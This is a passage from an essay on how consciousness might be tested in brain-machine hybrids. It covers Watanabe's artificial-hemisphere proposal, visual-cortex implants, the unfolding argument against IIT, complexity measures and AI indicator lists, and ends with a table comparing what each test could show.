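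A failed test would probably teach us more than a pass, although Schneider meant the pass to be the informative result. If a volunteer says that half of her visual field has vanished, hardly anyone on either side would tell the surgeon to continue.

### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe wants to replace much more of the brain at once. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), he argues that we should test a machine's consciousness by connecting it to our own brain and "seeing for ourselves".

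Watanabe's laboratory at the University of Tokyo plans to build a large network of simulated spiking neurons, using wiring data from real brains, and train it until its activity resembles that of a mammal's brain. Surgeons would then connect this artificial hemisphere to one of a volunteer's own hemispheres, in place of the other. If the volunteer keeps her left hemisphere, the machine receives visual input from everything to the left of where she is looking. According to OIST's *Methods and Assumptions for Uploading Consciousness in 20 Years* (2020), a summary of a lecture by Watanabe, if she sees the two halves as one scene, he would conclude that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness has joined hers.

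The connection would run through the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures. According to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, surgeons would cut these bundles and insert a flat chip with electrodes on both faces. A coating of living tissue would help the severed axons grow onto the chip and attach firmly. Watanabe wants to read from and write to every axon needed to unite the two halves. He doubts that ordinary electrodes in the grey matter could do this. He cites a 2009 study by Histed, Bonin and Reid, who found that a small current there excites sparse, scattered cells rather than a compact group around the electrode's tip.

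All this is still theoretical. In 2022 Watanabe thought the hardware might be ready in about a decade, but he expected it to be harder to make the simulated network behave like a brain. Getting severed axons to regrow could also be a serious obstacle, since in an adult brain they rarely grow back far by themselves.

The test depends on how the two hemispheres normally contribute to visual experience. If one hemisphere produced all of it and the other only sent information, the volunteer could see the whole scene while the machine saw nothing, just as blind people see phosphenes although the camera is not conscious. Watanabe assumes that the hemispheres form a "master-master" system, in which each produces the experience of its own half of the scene. He bases this on split-brain patients, who in his view have two independent streams of consciousness, though Pinto and colleagues dispute that.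 Even if Watanabe is right about two living hemispheres, one connected to a machine might work differently.

The living hemisphere might be able to produce the report alone. The volunteer speaks with her left hemisphere, so anything she says about the machine's half of the scene depends on signals that crossed the chip, and a machine without experience could presumably send the same signals. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, replies that the natural fibres don't carry all the visual detail that people consciously see. He argues that if the interface copies this arrangement and the volunteer still sees the machine's half in fine detail, the detail must belong to an experience in the machine. He thinks researchers should even be able to find two objects that she can tell apart by how they look, although the interface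 carries nothing that distinguishes them. He admits that this is "clearly violating the law of physics", but thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains.

This reply fails even if we accept its assumptions. She can say which object she saw only if something that distinguishes the two crosses the interface. Otherwise, her left hemisphere will send the same commands to her mouth in both cases. The machine could answer by moving the hand it controls, but that report would come from the part whose consciousness is in doubt.

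Watanabe's explanation is that consciousness consists of rapid, chaotic fluctuations in neural activity, while average firing determines its content. A small local change spreads through these fluctuations to the whole brain, too scrambled for anyone to decode. He proposes a simpler animal experiment to test this. Researchers would cut the connections between two living hemispheres and install an artificial link that can either pass on the fluctuations or filter them out. The animal would then compare objects on its left and right. If it succeeded only when the fluctuations got through, he would count that as strong support. The experiment would be a good test of whether the brain uses the fluctuations, but they could help the animal compare objects without being consciousness itself.

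The volunteer could not tell much better than the scientists watching her whether the artificial hemisphere was conscious. She would judge that the scene was complete using a living hemisphere that received the usual signals, much as the introspection module receives the usual reply from a chip. Watanabe also wants to use the procedure to move people into machines, and someone who relied on a false pass would give up her brain for a machine that felt nothing. According to the blog Practical Ethics, each living hemisphere would first merge with an artificial one, and surgeons would then join the two artificial hemispheres.

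### Controlling more and more of the visual cortex

Gidon and colleagues predict a limit on visual implants if experience depends on neurons affecting one another. Researchers could also test this prediction, without replacing any tissue. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) presents the rival conjecture that experience depends on which neural states occur, not on what caused them. On that view, a person could never tell from her experience alone whether her brain or a device had produced a state, and more control over her neurons would keep improving her vision as long as the pattern was right.

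Current visual implants are far too small to test which of these views is right. The largest array that Gidon and colleagues mention had 65,536 channels and only recorded neural activity, whereas the primary visual cortex alone has well over a hundred million neurons.

In a suitable trial, researchers would show a participant the same simple shapes while raising the share of visual neurons under the device's control. The device would not control the brain areas she uses to report what she sees. The researchers would measure how bright and clear the shapes looked to her, how weak a stimulus she could detect, how close two spots could be before they merged, and whether she recognised each shape. They would also have to record her neurons' firing to check that it matched the intended pattern. Gidon and colleagues' prediction would come true if her vision first improved and then got worse, even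 though the firing kept getting closer to the natural pattern.

Poor stimulation could easily produce the same curve. Current from neighbouring electrodes can spread to the same cells, so separate spots blur together. Neurons become less responsive after repeated pulses, and a large group that fires at the same time conveys little detail. Too much stimulation can also cause a seizure. Every theory of consciousness predicts worse vision under these conditions.

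Only a device like the voltage clamp would stop the neurons from influencing one another, so adding electrodes also doesn't by itself add that control. Researchers could compare such a device with one that started the same activity and let it spread naturally. If clamping gave worse vision when the firing was equally accurate, that would be a reason to take the prediction seriously.

Poor stimulation could weaken the participant's vision for ordinary reasons, but perfect stimulation would hide the loss that Gidon and colleagues predict. Suppose a device makes every neuron in her visual cortex fire exactly as it would if she were looking at a triangle. The rest of her brain would receive the usual signals from her visual cortex, so she would say that she sees a clear triangle, whatever had happened to her experience. She might notice that shifting her attention to one corner no longer makes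 any difference, because the device blocks the signals that would normally alter her visual cortex. But every theory predicts that too, since the device has taken away an ability.

### When reports stop being evidence

During whole-brain replay, the participant's button press is not evidence that she sees green, because the device makes her press the button whether or not she sees it. Asking her after the device is off may not help, since the replay could leave her with a memory of seeing green a second time even if she didn't.

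Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, raise a similar worry about theories that tie consciousness to loops in a network. In a recurrent network, a unit's output can come back and affect it later. In a feedforward network, signals only travel in one direction. Mathematicians have proved that networks of both kinds can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as anyone likes. Engineers can therefore in principle "unfold" a recurrent network into a feedforward one that behaves in the same way, though it usually needs many more units. According to IIT, a feedforward network has a Φ of zero and no experience. Doerig and colleagues argue as follows:

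1. Scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that depend on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that a particular kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out what the brain basis of consciousness is.
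5. So a theory that requires loops is false if the feedforward system is conscious, and untestable if its supporters insist that the system is not.

They give an example close to the cortical chip in case D. A surgeon replaces the recurrent areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same spike trains. The patient still enjoys the sound of rain and follows conversations, and she does as well as before in every hearing experiment. A proponent of IIT has to say that she has lost whatever those areas contributed to her experience, although nothing she says or does will ever show it.

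Engineers could also raise Φ without changing behaviour, by inserting a network with a very high Φ and cancelling its effect on the output. Doerig and colleagues add that, if IIT is correct, such a system could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, object that if matching inputs and outputs make IIT untestable, they make most of functionalism untestable too. Most functionalists think the algorithm matters, and different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Ned Block's Blockhead, for example, produces it with an enormous lookup table. Doerig and colleagues think global workspace theory avoids this problem, because a feedforward network can also broadcast. They describe one in which each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next and other processes can read them at any point. That is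 a fair answer for a theorist who only cares that broadcasting happens, but it doesn't help Kanai and Ma. They require two systems to match when someone interferes with their parts, so they have to treat the feedforward implant as organised differently from the tissue.

Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on humans before turning to very different systems, using neural evidence and people's accounts of their experience as well as behaviour. This is sensible, and it makes IIT testable in ordinary brains. But it helps little with the hearing implant, because a workspace theory and IIT could both fit all the evidence from ordinary people and still disagree about whether the patient hears the rain, and her own testimony couldn't settle the question.

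In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer their critics with a further objection. IIT starts from axioms about what experience is like, which its proponents know from their own experience. They argue that if experience can differ completely from what people report, we can't trust the reports that support the axioms. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses gradual replacement to show a related tension in what IIT implies about self-knowledge. A proponent of IIT can reply that experience and report match in brains that evolved naturally and differ only in systems that engineers have altered. That protects the axioms, but it also means nobody should rely on reports from someone with a cortical chip.

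### Complexity measures and indicator lists

Doctors can already assess consciousness in some patients who are unable to report anything. In a method that Adenauer Casali and colleagues published in 2013, a magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a computer measures how compressible the recording is. In an awake brain, different areas respond in different ways, so the recording is hard to compress and gets a high complexity score. The score is lower in deep sleep because the response tends to stay local or look much the same everywhere. *Illuminating consciousness* reports that measures of integrated information also change between coma and waking, and even between resting with closed eyes and watching a film.

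Doerig and colleagues accept that such measures can detect consciousness in people even if IIT is false. A brain has to process a lot of information inside a small skull, and a densely recurrent network makes this easier. High complexity might therefore accompany consciousness in humans without being the same thing as consciousness. An artificial part doesn't have to meet the same constraints, so the connection might not hold for a hybrid.

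Suppose a chip has replaced a tenth of a patient's cortex and the rest of her brain is awake. The living part would give a complex response to the pulse, so she would get a high score whether or not the chip contributes to her experience. Engineers could disturb the chip separately and compress a record of its internal states, but they would have to decide which states to record, how often to record them, and what score separates conscious chips from unconscious ones. Casali's team could calibrate its method on people who were awake or who described dreams after waking, but no comparable group of chips exists.

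The choice of what to measure depends on a theory. A computer that simulated an awake brain in detail could produce a simulated scalp recording with a high score. A computational functionalist might find this relevant. Tononi and Koch would not. They think only the physical computer could have any experience, not the brain it simulates, just as a simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer running it.

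Neurons on a chip are easier to measure, since the same electrodes can disturb the cells and record their response. But the score is no easier to interpret, because a complex response, like the assembloids' electrical signs of anaesthesia, might occur in tissue that was never conscious.

For computers, researchers use lists of indicators instead. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compiled 14 properties from several scientific theories, including a workspace with limited capacity and a monitor that separates reliable perceptions from noise. They adopted computational functionalism as a working assumption and treated systems with more of these properties as better candidates for consciousness.

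Such a list isn't useful for assessing T15 and his decoder together, because T15 has most of the properties by himself. Assessors could instead ask which properties the pair would lose without the device. If the decoder were disconnected, T15 would lose his fluent speech, which isn't on the list. Removing a chip from the cortex might destroy a workspace, but the failure of a pacemaker might too, so the loss wouldn't by itself show that the chip was part of the workspace.

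The list has a different gap for neural cultures. It gives a culture and a computer with the same architecture the same score, but a biological naturalist thinks the difference between them is what matters. Assessors could add synaptic chemistry or self-maintenance to the list, but they would have to take a side in the dispute to decide how much each property counts.

### Could any result change someone's mind?

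*Falsification and consciousness* describes the usual assumption that nobody can observe consciousness directly, so researchers have to infer it from reports or behaviour. A test can therefore count against a position only if the position makes a wrong prediction about reports or behaviour. Most of the entries below are inferred from the positions, since their defenders have rarely discussed these tests.

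| Test | Functionalism | Biological naturalism | IIT | Would any result count against a position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip test | Experience survives if the chip fills the right roles | Experience may shrink, perhaps without any change in reports | A conventional chip removes what the tissue contributed, perhaps without any change in reports | A pass counts against a biological theory only if it predicts that the volunteer's reports or abilities will change. After a failure, a functionalist can say that the chip missed a role |
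| Artificial hemisphere | The machine sees its half if it has the right organisation | The living half may report a whole scene while the machine sees nothing | The two form one subject only if the hardware gives the pair a higher Φ than either part | Probably not, because the right signals could produce the report without any experience in the machine |
| Controlling more of the visual cortex | No limit if the pattern of activity is enough; a limit if neurons must affect one another | Depends on which process matters; Block's candidate gives no clear reason to expect a limit | Experience weakens as the device reduces Φ | Worse vision despite accurate firing would count against the view that the pattern is enough, if researchers could rule out poor stimulation. Good vision would not refute IIT |
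| Whole-brain replay | Experience ends if it depends on causal roles; it may continue if activity is enough | Depends on which process matters | Experience ends | No, because the device fixes the report |
| Feedforward hearing implant | Hearing survives if only the function matters; it may not if the internal steps matter | Hearing may be lost if it depended on the living tissue | Whatever the replaced areas contributed is lost | No, because the patient says and does the same in every case |
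| Complexity measures | A high score is a useful sign in people, but the organisation matters more | A high score means little without the right living processes | The score matters if it tracks the Φ of the physical system | In people, yes: reliable reports of vivid experience at very low complexity would count against IIT if the score tracks Φ. In a chip, there is no independent check |
| Indicator lists | More indicators make consciousness more likely | The indicators are not enough | The physical wiring matters, whatever the program does | No, because the list applies theories that people already accept |
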